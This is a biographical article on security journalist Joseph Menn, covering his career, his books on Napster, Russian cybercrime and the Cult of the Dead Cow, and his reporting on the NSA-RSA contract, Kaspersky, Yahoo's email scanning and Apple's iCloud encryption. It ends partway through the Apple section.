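# Joseph Menn: career, books and reporting on hacking and AI security

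## Menn's posts and dates, from the Charlotte Observer to the Washington Post

Joseph Menn is an American journalist who has written about computer security since 1999, for the Los Angeles Times, the Financial Times, Reuters and, from early 2022, the Washington Post. The Post laid him off on February 4, 2026. He has also written three books of his own: one on the music-sharing service Napster, one on Russian cybercrime and one on the Cult of the Dead Cow, a hacker group started in Lubbock, Texas, in 1984.

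Readers who follow AI risk tend to come across Menn through hacking, where AI has already changed what attackers and defenders can do. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn to produce text and code from large amounts of text, which also lets them search other people's code for mistakes. Menn discussed this on the podcast Cyber Focus. According to Kauffman's *How hacker culture helped shape today’s cyber ethics*, he argued that companies and governments rush to adopt each new technology and leave security for later. AI is now exposing that neglect, which Menn said "has now become a forest fire." He also covered the subject as news. Prowly's media database entry, *Joseph Menn*, lists a Post story about the United States cutting its cyber defenses while AI boosted attacks.

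Most of the dates below come from staff announcements in the trade press. The years for the Charlotte Observer and Bloomberg are partly inferred.

| Employer | From | To | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotte Observer | probably late 1980s | not known | police, city hall, courts |
| Bloomberg News | June 1997 at the latest | 1999 at the latest | tobacco industry, legal matters |
| Los Angeles Times | 1999 | early 2009 | technology, security, Disney and News Corp. |
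| Financial Times | March 16, 2009 | by mid-January 2012 | Silicon Valley, security, privacy |
| Reuters | January 17, 2012 | early 2022 | technology investigations, security |
| Washington Post | early 2022 | February 4, 2026 | hacking, surveillance, privacy, disinformation |

### Harvard, Charlotte and Bloomberg

Menn grew up in the Boston area and majored in English at Harvard. In 1986 he was executive editor for features at the Harvard Crimson, the student daily, under Joseph Kahn, who later became executive editor of the New York Times. In *A Young Man in a Hurry*, The Fine Print's profile of Kahn, Menn recalled that only three of the 38 people on that year's executive board were on financial aid, though most Harvard students were at the time. He attributed this to the hours, about 60 a week, and said it had struck him as really unfair.

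Menn's first professional job was at the Charlotte Observer in North Carolina. *Tech reporter Menn among the Washington Post layoffs* (Roush, 2026), a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News, lists his beats there as police, city hall and courts but gives no years. Kahn graduated in 1987. Menn was on the same student board, so he plausibly left Harvard at about the same time, which would mean he started in Charlotte in the late 1980s. How long he stayed is unknown.

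He then joined Bloomberg News in what Roush calls its early days, and wrote about legal matters and the tobacco industry. Bloomberg's publishing arm brought out a book he co-wrote, *The People vs. Big Tobacco*, in early 1998. Publishers Weekly's review, *The People vs. Big Tobacco* (1997), credits Menn and his co-authors with breaking the story of the June 1997 settlement, in which US cigarette makers agreed to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, so he was at Bloomberg by then. The review lists Carrick Mollenkamp, Adam Levy and Menn as authors, and Bookwire's trade listing, *The People vs. Big Tobacco*, adds Jeffrey Rothfeder. The book drew on secret negotiations and on papers leaked by a paralegal to show what tobacco executives knew about nicotine.

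### Los Angeles Times, Financial Times, Reuters

Menn joined the Los Angeles Times in 1999 as a technology business writer in San Francisco. *Joseph Menn*, a biography on the security news site SC Media, dates his first cybersecurity stories to the same year. He also spent three years in Los Angeles covering the entertainment industry. The newspaper's *Joseph Menn’s bio* (2008) credits him with "virtually every tech beat" there and lists his subjects at the time as privacy and security, Microsoft and the Los Angeles technology scene.

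According to that biography, he was also taking leave through the end of 2008 to write another book. He was still on leave when he resigned in early 2009, so his ten years at the paper include a long stretch away from daily reporting. *Fatal System Error*, the book on Russian cybercrime, came out in 2010.

When Menn left for the Financial Times, he wrote his own farewell note to colleagues as a mock news story, which Talking Biz News printed. In it he described his "meteoric arc" from technology business staff writer in San Francisco to technology business staff writer in Los Angeles. He listed some of the work he was proudest of, including his coverage of computer security, Microsoft and the Hollywood writers' strike, and reporting in 2000 that, by his account, destroyed the web company Digital Entertainment Network. He joked that the move was an act of faith in "an obviously doomed medium."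 He then worked for two newspapers and a news agency over almost seventeen years.

At the Financial Times, Menn covered security, digital media, privacy and the computer industry from the San Francisco bureau for less than three years. Reuters hired him in December 2011 to do investigative stories, and he started on January 17, 2012, still in San Francisco. *Reuters hires Menn from FT* (Roush, 2011) quotes Jonathan Weber, the news agency's West Coast bureau chief, telling staff to expect "deep-dive stories" on technology and Silicon Valley. Menn's subjects hardly changed, but an investigative reporter can spend weeks or months on a story that a beat reporter would have to file in a day. He also mentored a team of Reuters reporters who covered major hacks and cyberwar.

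Menn stayed at Reuters for ten years, longer than anywhere except the Los Angeles Times. *Reuters investigative security reporter Menn leaving* (Roush, 2022) highlights two pieces of his work from that decade: an exclusive about the security company RSA and the National Security Agency, and reporting on Russian propaganda accounts that promoted the QAnon conspiracy movement early on.

### What a security reporter covers

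Many stories on this beat begin with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. For example, a login page might accept a carefully built string of text in place of a password. An exploit is the code or method that uses a vulnerability to break in. Reporters need to distinguish the two because a vulnerability that a criminal gang is already exploiting is more urgent than one with no known exploit.

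Someone who finds a vulnerability can tell the company and give it time to fix the flaw before anyone publishes, which security people call coordinated disclosure. They can also publish at once, which embarrasses the company and gives attackers the means to exploit the flaw that same day, or they can sell or use what they know. Using it may lead to a breach, in which intruders get at data that a company or government agency was supposed to protect. The reporter then wants to know who got in and how long the company knew, and the second answer often makes the better story.

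In *On the frontlines of investigative journalism in cybersecurity*, a talk for the security company runZero, Menn described how he moved from police reporting to covering cybersecurity. He said the stories he finds most compelling involve the overlap between organized criminal groups and the intelligence services of countries such as Russia and China, and have little to do with mergers or share prices. Criminals and spies use the same tools and sometimes the same people, which makes it harder to identify who was behind a hack. A former police reporter has an advantage here, because someone has to establish who did it before turning to the diplomatic side of the story.

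Surveillance may not require a break-in. A company that can read its customers' messages can hand them to a government that has the legal power to demand them. End-to-end encryption prevents this by scrambling data so that only the users can read it, not the company that carries or stores it. Police and intelligence agencies dislike this kind of encryption, and some governments have pressed companies for a backdoor, a deliberate hidden way into a system or an encryption method. From the outside, a backdoor can look just like an accidental vulnerability. Proving that it was deliberate takes documents or people with direct knowledge, and the RSA exclusive was a story of this type.

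While at Reuters, Menn discussed his book *Cult of the Dead Cow* in a Forcepoint podcast interview of the same name. He predicted that any serious, successful security worker will sooner or later be asked to build a backdoor. He worried that people who enter the field through college and a large employer, without the rule-breaking youth of the older hackers, may never have thought about how to answer.

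Those older hackers are among Menn's main sources, but they are awkward to rely on. Many have used pseudonyms for decades, and some broke the law when they were young. Some also practice hacktivism, hacking for a political or social cause (members of the Cult of the Dead Cow coined the word), so they have a message to promote as well as facts to offer. Others have moved into places where a reporter badly needs contacts. In the Forcepoint interview, Menn gave the example of Mudge, a Cult of the Dead Cow member who later ran the cybersecurity program at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and then worked at Google. A reporter who has covered the field since 1999 may have met such people before they became senior officials, when they were known only by their nicknames.

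Forcepoint's hosts asked Menn why the group had let him in. He replied that its members had read his work and had talked to people from his Napster book who felt he had treated them fairly. He also credited the statute of limitations. Menn explains to sources how he works before they commit. He told the group that the book would be "generally positive" and that he would not hide crimes or misbehavior. In the end all the members let him use their real names, which he had not expected.

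Menn described the result as "more of a joint venture," built on interests he and the group shared. That is candid, but it is also a reason for some care, because few investigative reporters would tell a company in advance that their story about it will be generally positive. The promise not to hide misconduct limits the damage, but readers of his work on hackers should know that this kind of access came with an understanding about tone.

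### The Washington Post and the layoff

Menn moved to the Washington Post in early 2022. Roush reported on January 27 that he was leaving Reuters, but no announcement gives his first day at the Post. USENIX, an association of computing researchers and engineers, described his subject there as "digital threats," which in practice meant hacking, surveillance, privacy and disinformation.

Menn had already taken on most of this wider remit himself before the Post made it official. He had covered privacy since his time at the Los Angeles Times, and his QAnon reporting at Reuters dealt with disinformation. Combining the subjects also makes sense, because a government that steals a politician's email and then feeds it to fake accounts is running one operation, and a newsroom that covers hacking and propaganda separately will probably see only half of it.

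Menn's job at the Post lasted about four years. On the morning of February 4, 2026, the paper's executive editor, Matt Murray, and its head of human resources, Wayne Connell, announced cuts across the newsroom in a call with all staff. The fullest account of the call is *A Dismantling of the Washington Post* (2026), in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). The paper was closing its sports department and its books section, suspending the podcast Post Reports and shrinking its foreign coverage. It laid off all its Middle East correspondents and editors, its Ukraine bureau chief, and the reporter who covered Amazon, which the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, founded. Two days later CJR put the loss at a third of the staff. Roush reported the same day that Menn was among those who lost their jobs.

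Murray said the paper had failed to update its model and operations over many years and needed a "strategic reset." Staff members who spoke anonymously to CJR instead blamed a single event, Bezos's late decision in 2024 to pull the editorial board's endorsement of Kamala Harris, after which more than 250,000 readers canceled their subscriptions. One of them also mentioned the traffic that publishers lose to AI summaries, but noted that every other publication has the same problem. Both accounts can be true, since losing that many subscribers hurts a business more when it is already weak.

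Neither account explains why the Post cut Menn's job in particular. Murray told staff that politics and government would still be the largest part of the news operation and that the remaining foreign bureaus would focus on national security. A reporter who covers state hacking would seem to fit that plan well.

Since then Menn has appeared mostly as an author and a guest. In March 2026 two security companies announced a private book signing with him during the RSA Conference, a large annual security conference in San Francisco. Later that year he discussed hacker culture and AI as the guest in *Ready. Or Not. Episode 2*, part of an interview series run by the data-protection company Commvault. Some biographies, including SC Media's and Perseus Books' *Joseph Menn*, are out of date and still place him at the Post. As of December 2026, no announcement of a new staff job or newsletter has turned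 up.

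## Three books: Napster, Russian cybercrime and the Cult of the Dead Cow

Menn published three solo books: *All the Rave* (2003) while at the Los Angeles Times, *Fatal System Error* (2010) while at the Financial Times, and *Cult of the Dead Cow* (2019) while at Reuters. The first two are about things that went badly wrong. He wrote the third because he wanted some good news. It led a US senator to accuse Reuters of helping his opponent.

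### All the Rave (2003)

Napster was a program for finding music on other people's computers. Shawn Fanning wrote it in 1999, when he was an 18-year-old college student from Massachusetts. Users picked a folder of songs to share, and the program sent a list of the titles to Napster's servers. Anyone who searched for a song got a list of online users who had it, then downloaded it directly from one of their computers. Napster never held a copy of the music, but it ran the index that users needed to find songs, so the record companies could sue it.

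Napster signed up 40 million users and had practically no income, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Sheet Music* (2003). Menn wanted to know what had been going on inside the company, whose downfall most people blame on the music industry. He later told the security journalist Dennis Fisher, in Fisher's *Q&A*, that he had meant to show how crazy Silicon Valley was in the late 1990s. He said teenagers made ideal guides because an 18-year-old knows nothing about venture capital, so the reader can learn how it works along with him. Publishers Weekly's *All the Rave*, a favorable review, lists his sources as interviews with key players, emails, court papers and internal documents.

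Menn's main finding was that Shawn's uncle, John Fanning, took 70% of the company early on, leaving at most 30% for the nephew who had invented Napster. A reader's blog post, Hapgood's *Napster, “All the Rave” (Notes)* (2014), says the uncle's influence made it hard to raise money and govern the company. Investors in a young company want enough shares left to hire good managers, and they want to be able to outvote a bad decision. At Napster, they needed John Fanning's agreement for both. In Menn's account, as retold in Salon's *A file-trading ship of fools* (2003), everyone else at Napster saw through John Fanning, but Shawn never quite did. Menn adapted the book for the Boston Globe under the title "The Man Who Hijacked Napster."

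The record companies sued Napster in December 1999, accusing it of helping its users infringe copyright. To win, they had to show that the company knew what its users were doing. Sean Parker, a co-founder, had written in a company document about the need to stay ignorant of users' real names because they were exchanging pirated music. A federal appeals court cited that document in February 2001, when it found that Napster had known about the infringement and the court upheld most of the case for an injunction. Napster shut the service down that July.

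With that document in evidence, Napster would probably have lost in court under any owner. The control held by the uncle, John Fanning, better explains why no rescue came before the judges ruled. The Austin Chronicle's reviewer says the company's leaders bungled repeated chances to sell high, and calls Fanning the chief culprit.

The Washington Post's reviewer called the book "richly reported," in a review quoted by the legal research blog beSpacific. Investigative Reporters and Editors, an American journalists' association, named it a finalist for its book award. The book later went out of print, and an audio edition came out in 2016.

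### Fatal System Error (2010)

In a denial-of-service attack, someone floods a website with so many requests that real customers cannot get through. The attacker does not have to break into the site. He needs many machines that will send requests on command, usually home computers that he has infected without their owners' knowledge.

Online bookmakers were especially good targets for extortion gangs. They take a large share of their bets in the hours before a big race or match, so an outage then can cost them more than the gang is demanding. Many were also based offshore, in places such as Costa Rica, and could not expect much help from the FBI. The gangs emailed a demand for money, often with a short attack to show that the threat was serious.

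Menn follows two people who fought back. Barrett Lyon was a young Californian who built Prolexic Technologies, one of the first companies to sell protection against these attacks. Such companies put a very large network in front of a customer's site to absorb the flood and pass on only genuine visitors. Andy Crocker was a detective with Britain's National Hi-Tech Crime Unit and, according to Hachette Book Group's *Fatal System Error*, a Welsh former boxer.

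In 2004 Lyon identified a hacker who was running major attacks on business sites. Crocker was sent to Russia by his unit to find the gang and learn who its members worked for. Russian police arrested Ivan Maksakov, Alexander Petrov and Denis Stepanov, and in 2006 a Russian court sentenced each of them to eight years in prison.

Russia's jailing of three hackers is also slightly awkward for the book's best-known claim, that the Russian state protected criminal hackers. But Menn's claim was about people further up. He drew on access to Russian officials and to businesses run by organized crime, and on what Lyon and Crocker learned as they moved from the young men who launched the attacks toward the people who profited. Such evidence can show that the police left a particular suspect alone, but it is much harder to show why. From the outside, the case looks much the same whether a local official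 was bribed or an intelligence agency found the suspect useful, and neither would prove a policy set in Moscow.

Menn has since described the finding more broadly, telling Fisher he had reported that the Russian government "was in cahoots with organized criminal hackers," which he said was a radical thing to publish in 2010. In another podcast interview, Bittner's *Cult of the Dead Cow author Joseph Menn extended interview*, he called the relationship an alliance.

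The best support for the stronger version of Menn's claim came seven years after the book. In March 2017 the US Justice Department charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, with directing, paying and protecting criminal hackers who stole data on 500 million Yahoo accounts. One of those hackers, Karim Baratov, pleaded guilty that November. The charges describe the kind of arrangement Menn had reported, but they involve different people and a different crime, so they don't confirm what he wrote about the gambling gangs.

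Palo Alto Networks' *The Cybersecurity Canon*, a list of recommended security books, recommends the book as a first reference on how cybercrime became a business. Its committee nominated the book for the canon's hall of fame in 2014. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and benefits when readers are alarmed, so its praise deserves slightly less weight. The publisher's claim that the internet "might not survive" has not held up. Menn's less dramatic complaint that the law lets companies sell bad software without being liable for the damage has aged better.

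### Cult of the Dead Cow (2019)

By the late 2010s, plenty of books had described how terrible computer security was, and Menn did not want to write another. He told Bittner he wanted something hopeful that was still "truthful and important," and a group that had been around for thirty-five years seemed likely to provide it.

The founders of the Cult of the Dead Cow were boys of about 11 to 14 who had been kicked off the local bulletin board in Lubbock for being too young and ignorant. A bulletin board was a computer that people dialed into by phone, often one at a time. The boys set up their own and took their name from an abandoned slaughterhouse. Kevin Wheeler, then known as Swamp Rat, led them. They wrote jokes, stories and hacking tips as text files, which they numbered so that people running other boards would want the complete set. About fifty people have belonged to the group over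 the years, with no more than about twenty active at once.

Menn's *Special Report* (2019), a Reuters story adapted from his book on the Cult of the Dead Cow, describes a joke file with real instructions for a pipe bomb. The file's writer later joined the group. Three teenagers in Montreal found the file, and one lost two fingers trying to follow it. The group left similar files up and added a warning.

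The group was very hard to fact-check. Members sometimes credited hacks or files that embarrassed them to a nonexistent colleague called Krass Katt. Menn made access to internal emails a condition of doing the book because, as he told Fisher, he could not take the word of "coyote tricksters" for anything. Wheeler held out the longest, but agreed when another member, Luke Benfey, threatened to send him a singing telegram.

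### The fight over Back Orifice

The group became famous in August 1998, when it released a program called Back Orifice at Def Con, the annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. Anyone who got the program onto a Windows 95 or 98 computer could watch and control that computer over a network. In its announcement, *Running a Microsoft Operating System on a Network?*, Cult of the Dead Cow presented the program as an administration tool useful for remote tech support. A few days later, the security company Internet Security Systems called it a backdoor in an advisory, *Cult of the Dead Cow Back Orifice Backdoor* (1998), and told customers that they could detect and remove it.

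Microsoft replied that customers who followed safe computing practices were not at risk. The Cult of the Dead Cow (1998) called this false in a point-by-point answer and said that people had downloaded Back Orifice at least 35,000 times in its first few days. Microsoft had a point, because Back Orifice did not exploit a vulnerability to get in. Someone had to run it first, usually because an attacker had tricked them. But the hackers had a better argument, because any program a user ran on those versions of Windows could take over the whole machine unnoticed, and telling people to be careful did not fix that.

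A year later the group released a sequel, Back Orifice 2000, written by Chris Rioux, a hacker known as DilDog. He pointed out on stage that Microsoft's own administration software could also be installed and run without the user noticing. According to The Outline, the group thought the only real difference between the two programs was who had made them.

Menn mostly takes the group's side. He told Bittner that its reason was "completely justifiable," since ordinary criminals could already get into these machines and Microsoft was doing nothing. He also told Fisher that the group's actions would certainly get more people hacked. His *Special Report* says the stunts worked, attributing this to company veterans and outside security experts. They may well be right, but Microsoft also had other reasons to improve security. Bill Gates ordered the company to put security first in January 2002, more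 than three years after Back Orifice and only months after the Code Red and Nimda worms infected huge numbers of Windows machines. Nobody knows how many people had their computers taken over by strangers in the meantime, and those people had no say in the matter.

The Cult of the Dead Cow shared four members with the L0pht, a Boston hacker collective that published careful warnings about vulnerabilities and testified to Congress in 1998. One of the four was Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, who much later became a whistleblower at Twitter. Menn describes the L0pht as the good cop and the Cult of the Dead Cow as the bad cop, which could put pressure on companies that ignored the L0pht's polite advisories.

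### Hacktivism and a useful lie

Laird Brown, who called himself Oxblood Ruffin, was largely responsible for the group's turn to politics. Another member, Misha Kubecka, had coined the word "hacktivism" in a 1996 email. At an event held by the EFF, a digital rights organization, Menn recalled that members then spread the term by using it in every interview they could at Def Con.

Brown's big story was about the Hong Kong Blondes, a band of Chinese dissidents who were supposedly attacking government networks with advice from the Cult of the Dead Cow. Wired and the Los Angeles Times reported it as true. Menn told Fisher that a large part of it, "if not all of it," was invented, and that only Brown had ever claimed to have met any of the Blondes.

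Menn is plainly uncomfortable with this, since reporters are supposed to catch made-up stories, but he argues that some good came of it. A man helping Tibetan exiles in India fend off Chinese malware read about the Blondes and contacted Brown. Brown later went to India and introduced the people there to the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that tracks how governments use technology against their own citizens. That contact produced the raw material for the lab's GhostNet report, which Menn calls the first public account of an advanced persistent threat, meaning a skilled intruder who stays inside a target's computers for a long time.

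Even if the introductions happened just as he describes, the lie may not have been necessary, because a true story about Tibetan exiles might have reached the same reader.

### How Menn got the O'Rourke story

On March 15, 2019, the day after Beto O'Rourke entered the race for president, Reuters published Menn's report that O'Rourke had belonged to the Cult of the Dead Cow as a teenager. O'Rourke told Menn that he had stolen long-distance phone service to get online. His old text files were still on the web under the name Psychedelic Warlord. One, written when he was 15, was a murder fantasy in which the narrator drives over two children. In another he imagined a society without money, and in a third he and a Jewish friend questioned a neo-Nazi and let him embarrass himself. Menn found no sign that O'Rourke had ever broken into a computer.

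O'Rourke confirmed the story the same day. He called his writing "really hateful, really bad stuff," according to The Texas Tribune's *Beto O’Rourke acknowledges involvement with hacking group as a teen* (2019), and said he was mortified to read it now.

Menn had known since 2017 that O'Rourke was a member of the Cult of the Dead Cow. While Menn was still deciding whether to write the book, members let slip that one of them sat in Congress but would not say who. He worked out that it was O'Rourke, who came from Texas, had played in a punk band and was the right age. Many members had come of age between 1983, when the film *WarGames* showed teenagers what hacking could do, and 1986, when Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Menn's best sources in the group would not confirm or deny the name unless he promised to publish nothing until after the November 2018 election, when O'Rourke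 was running against Senator Ted Cruz. Menn agreed, then offered O'Rourke the same terms and got his interview.

Cruz, who had won by less than three points, was furious. Fox News quoted his complaint that Reuters had evidence O'Rourke "may have committed multiple felonies" and withheld it to help O'Rourke win. His claim went beyond what Menn had reported. Stealing phone service worth less than $1,500 is a misdemeanor in Texas, and it is unclear whether O'Rourke exceeded that amount. For most of his active time in the group, he was also under 17, too young for the state to prosecute him for it. Reuters answered that Menn had been on book leave when he agreed to the embargo, and that such agreements are common.

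The Washington Examiner's *Amid tight Senate race, Reuters reporter sat on Beto hacking story* blamed Menn for the delay, citing his own account of the meeting, in which he brought up the date before O'Rourke could. That account is in Lee's *Backstory* (2019), an interview Reuters published alongside Menn's story. But in the same interview Menn says the group's members had already made the delay a condition, so he was passing on their demand to a candidate who had not asked for it.

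Townhall (2019), a conservative site, asked why Menn could not have confirmed the story some other way when he had more than a dozen named sources. But those sources were members of the group, which was insisting on the delay. Without promising to wait, he would have had only a good guess. He could perhaps have looked for confirmation outside the group, such as from people who had used O'Rourke's old bulletin board, but he would probably have lost the book by doing so.

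There are two better reasons to be uneasy. First, Menn's sources were not neutral about the election. Adam O'Donnell, a member, co-hosted a San Francisco fundraiser for O'Rourke's Senate campaign, and a few others held early ones too. Menn disclosed this in his story, but it means that people raising money for a candidate also decided when voters could learn about his past. The second reason is Menn's own defense. He wrote on Twitter that O'Rourke was now running for president and "people should hear the missing part of his story," but Texans choosing a senator had just as good a claim to hear it.

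### "Might just save the world"

Reviewers criticized the book's subtitle, *How the Original Hacking Supergroup Might Just Save the World*. Messina, in *Cult of the Dead Cow and Its Mission to Save the World*, complained that Menn never explains what makes a group a supergroup, how this one would save the world or what it would save the world from. He still gave the book three trench coats out of four. Publishers Weekly called the book "well-told if sometimes overreaching" and said it only skimmed many of the group's projects.

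Angela Nagle, writing in the New York Times, had a deeper objection. She saw "an ideological and political shallowness" behind the radical talk, and the same military and corporate power behind the new technology. Hacktivists, she argued, can't disrupt that power without risking their lives and freedom. She nonetheless called the book an invaluable resource, praise the publisher now quotes.

Other readers took the subtitle less literally. The reviewer for Shelf Awareness wrote that the book does not really argue the group will save the world, only that the sort of people it attracts could help human rights. In *Joseph Menn, Cult of the Dead Cow*, the German law professor Kumkar (2023) treats the idea that hacking might protect privacy and democracy as the book's surprise for outsiders. The warmest reviews came from people with ties to the security field or to Menn. Howard (2020), in *Book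 Review*, recommended the book for the Cybersecurity Canon's hall of fame, and the reviewer at the Journal of Cyber Policy mentions that he and Menn were college classmates.

Bittner asked Menn how the group could save the world. Menn thinks the people who run big technology companies missed the moral training that older hackers got from breaking rules when they were young. He said the world gets saved, "in theory," if those companies take ethics as seriously as the hackers did. He wants engineering schools to teach case studies such as the *Challenger* disaster, and the profession to have a tradition of free public-interest work, as law and medicine do.

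That program is sensible, but it doesn't require a supergroup. The group's practical record is stronger evidence. Rioux co-founded Veracode, which let companies check what the software they had bought was doing. At DARPA, Zatko set up a program that gave small grants to individual hackers. Some of Menn's other examples are less convincing. He credits the group with the later work of Alex Stamos at Facebook and of Window Snyder and Katie Moussouris at Microsoft because all three had worked at @stake, a security firm that some members helped start. By that standard, almost any good early employer in the field could claim to be saving the world. Menn shows well that a small group had far more influence than its size would suggest, but the subtitle promises much more.

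PublicAffairs released a revised paperback of *Cult of the Dead Cow* on December 2, 2025. Its parent company, Hachette Book Group, lists one addition, an afterword with updates on the group. At 288 pages, the paperback is as long as the earlier one, so the main text has probably changed little. In April 2026, the group published *Twenty-Five Years Later, Still Burning*, a statement marking the anniversary of a declaration that named state censorship as hacktivism's enemy.

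## Scoops on surveillance, encryption and company security

Most sources for Menn's biggest news stories stayed anonymous, unlike the hackers in *Cult of the Dead Cow*, who eventually let him use their real names. The news sources withheld their names because they were describing classified orders, secret contracts or the private business of former employers. Readers had to judge the stories by how many sources Menn had, what jobs they had held and how carefully the accused worded their replies.

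### The NSA's $10 million contract with RSA

RSA sold encryption tools that other companies built into their products. In the 1990s it led the campaign against the Clipper Chip, a US government plan to put a chip in phones and computers so that officials with a warrant could get past encryption. RSA's posters showed a sinking ship and the words "Sink Clipper!"

Menn (2013) reported for Reuters in *Secret Contract Tied NSA and Security Industry Pioneer* that the security company RSA took $10 million from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. Under the contract, an NSA formula for generating random numbers became the default in BSafe, RSA's toolkit for software developers.

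Computers make encryption keys from random numbers. A key is a long number that an outsider must not be able to guess. To produce random numbers, a computer keeps a secret number, called the state, and runs it through a formula that gives an output and a new state. An eavesdropper who learns the state can run the same formula to get the same numbers, including the next key, and then read the messages without breaking the encryption itself.

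The NSA's formula, Dual Elliptic Curve, uses two fixed points on a curve, P and Q, which the agency supplied. Such a point can be multiplied by a whole number, but working backward from the result to the number should be too slow to be practical. The generator multiplies P by its state to get the next state, and multiplies Q by its state to get the output. If whoever chose the points made P equal to e times Q and kept e, they could multiply an output by e to get the next state. The generator drops a few bits of each output, but they could try all the possibilities. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) explains that someone who generated the points and sees enough output can predict everything that follows.

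Two people familiar with the contract told Menn about the $10 million. He also interviewed a dozen current and former RSA employees and named two of the former employees he quoted. Most of the dozen said the company had made a mistake in signing, and several said the government had misled it by presenting the formula as an advance. The NSA declined to comment.

On December 22, 2013, RSA published its full response, which "categorically" denied that it had signed a "secret contract" to put a "known flawed random number generator" into BSafe (RSA, 2013). But Menn had not reported that RSA knew about the flaw, and some of his sources thought the NSA had hidden it.

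RSA has a better objection based on the dates. It said it had made the formula its default in 2004, as part of an industry effort to strengthen encryption. Menn wrote that $10 million was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue for the previous year, which he put at $27.5 million in 2005, so the contract probably dates from 2006. If RSA and Menn are both right, the NSA was paying RSA to keep a setting it had already chosen, which makes the contract stranger but not obviously more innocent.

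At least nine experts withdrew as speakers from RSA's 2014 conference, according to ASIS's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014). RSA's executive chairman, Arthur Coviello, told attendees that coverage of the NSA allegations had left out details that cleared the company.

Later evidence mostly supported Menn's reporting. In March 2014 Reuters reported that academic researchers had found a second NSA-backed tool in RSA's software, according to iTnews' *NSA infiltrated RSA security more deeply than thought*. The tool, Extended Random, makes computers exchange more random data when they open a secure connection. It is harmless on its own, but it gives anyone exploiting Dual Elliptic Curve the longer run of output they need. RSA's chief technologist, Sam Curry, told Reuters, "We could have been more skeptical of NSA's intentions," as quoted in Dark Reading's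 *RSA Adopted Second Tool That Might Have Helped NSA Surveillance*.

The researchers found Extended Random switched off in the free copy of BSafe they took apart. Years later, some Canon printers failed to connect to software using a new version of TLS, the standard that secures web traffic, because they ran RSA's code with Extended Random turned on, and it used the same number that the new standard used for something else. Matthew Green, one of the researchers, concludes in Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of “Extended Random”* that RSA's commercial software did include the tool, in products that had nothing to do with government, but he warns that with backdoors "you never really get absolute proof."

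NIST, the US standards agency, removed Dual Elliptic Curve from its recommendations in 2015. That year, the NSA's research director, Michael Wertheimer, called his agency's failure to drop the formula sooner "regrettable," without admitting that anyone had planted a backdoor. None of this shows what RSA's managers knew when they signed.

### Kaspersky's rivals and the doctored files

Menn's RSA story was consistent with leaked NSA documents and with software that outsiders could examine. He had much less evidence for his story about Kaspersky Lab, the Moscow antivirus company. In *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, published by Reuters on August 14, Menn (2015) reported that Kaspersky had tricked competitors' products into treating harmless files as dangerous. He relied on two unnamed former employees, who said the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and that some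 rivals' programs had deleted or disabled important files on customers' PCs.

Antivirus companies share samples of suspicious files, partly through VirusTotal, a website that runs each file past many antivirus programs. In one of the alleged techniques, which Schneier describes in *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?*, Kaspersky's engineers took a common piece of PC software, injected bad code so that it looked infected, and sent it to VirusTotal anonymously. Rivals' programs would flag the doctored file and, if it looked enough like the original, might start flagging the clean version too.

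The former employees said the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered some of the attacks himself. According to iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, they said he partly wanted to punish smaller companies that he felt were copying his software.

Kaspersky called the story "complete BS" and said his company had been a victim of such tricks. In a blog post quoted in Softpedia's *Kaspersky Lab Accused of Creating Fake Malware to Discredit Competitors*, he blamed "disgruntled ex-employees" and complained that Reuters had published "WITHOUT A SHRED OF EVIDENCE."

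The chief executive of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main rival in Russia, offered partial support, telling Krebs on Security (2015) that both companies had experimented with ways to expose antivirus firms that blindly accepted other people's findings. He is more believable than a competitor would normally be because he was admitting his own company's part. But planting a test file to catch a copycat is less serious than getting a rival's product to delete files, which hurts customers who haven't copied anybody.

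No one ever established whether Kaspersky planted false alarms, or whether its co-founder ordered it. Antivirus programs often raise false alarms by mistake, so a planted one would not stand out. The two insiders may well have been telling the truth, but readers of the story had no way to check.

### Yahoo's search of incoming email

On October 4, 2016, Menn reported for Reuters that Yahoo had secretly built a program the year before to search all its customers' incoming email for information specified by US intelligence officials. Yahoo had searched hundreds of millions of accounts on behalf of either the NSA or the FBI, rather than handing over a particular suspect's messages.

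The first version of Menn's story, *Yahoo secretly scanned customer emails for U.S. intelligence* (2016), cited two former employees and a third person who knew about the events. The updated version, *Yahoo Secretly Scanned Customer Emails for U.S. Intelligence* (2016), cited three former employees and a fourth person, and changed the government's "directive" to a "demand."

Two of the former employees said chief executive Marissa Mayer's decision to obey had angered some senior executives and led the security chief, Alex Stamos, to leave in June 2015, according to a passage reprinted by infoDOCKET (2016).

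Yahoo called the article "misleading" and said the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems," according to IAPP's *Yahoo allegedly scanned emails for US intel but questions remain*. Because the denial is in the present tense, it leaves open the possibility that Yahoo ran the program in 2015 and then removed it.

Some critics made the more technical complaint that Menn wrote "scan" in some places and "search" in others. Email services already scan messages automatically for spam and viruses, so it matters what Yahoo's program did with a match and who saw it. The day after the story came out, WBUR's *Yahoo Scanned All Users' Incoming Emails For U.S. Government* (2016), a radio interview with Menn, still described the government's request as unclear.

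Google and Twitter were less guarded than Yahoo. Google said it had never received such a request and would answer "no way," and Twitter said it would go to court. Government officials stopped short of a full denial, according to a news report in a Cato Institute press file. That week, David Kaye, the United Nations' expert on freedom of expression, warned that this kind of monitoring could undermine the privacy people rely on to seek and share information online, according to Reuters' *Yahoo Email Scan Report Raises Human Rights Concerns* (2016).

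### Apple, the FBI and the British order

Apple used to hold a key to iPhone users' iCloud backups, so it could hand over their contents under a court order. On January 21, 2020, Menn (2020) reported for Reuters in *Apple dropped plan for encrypting backups after FBI complained* that the company had planned to give up that key and had told the FBI. The FBI objected that it would lose its most effective way of getting evidence against suspects with iPhones. When the two discussed phone security again the following year, Apple had dropped the plan.

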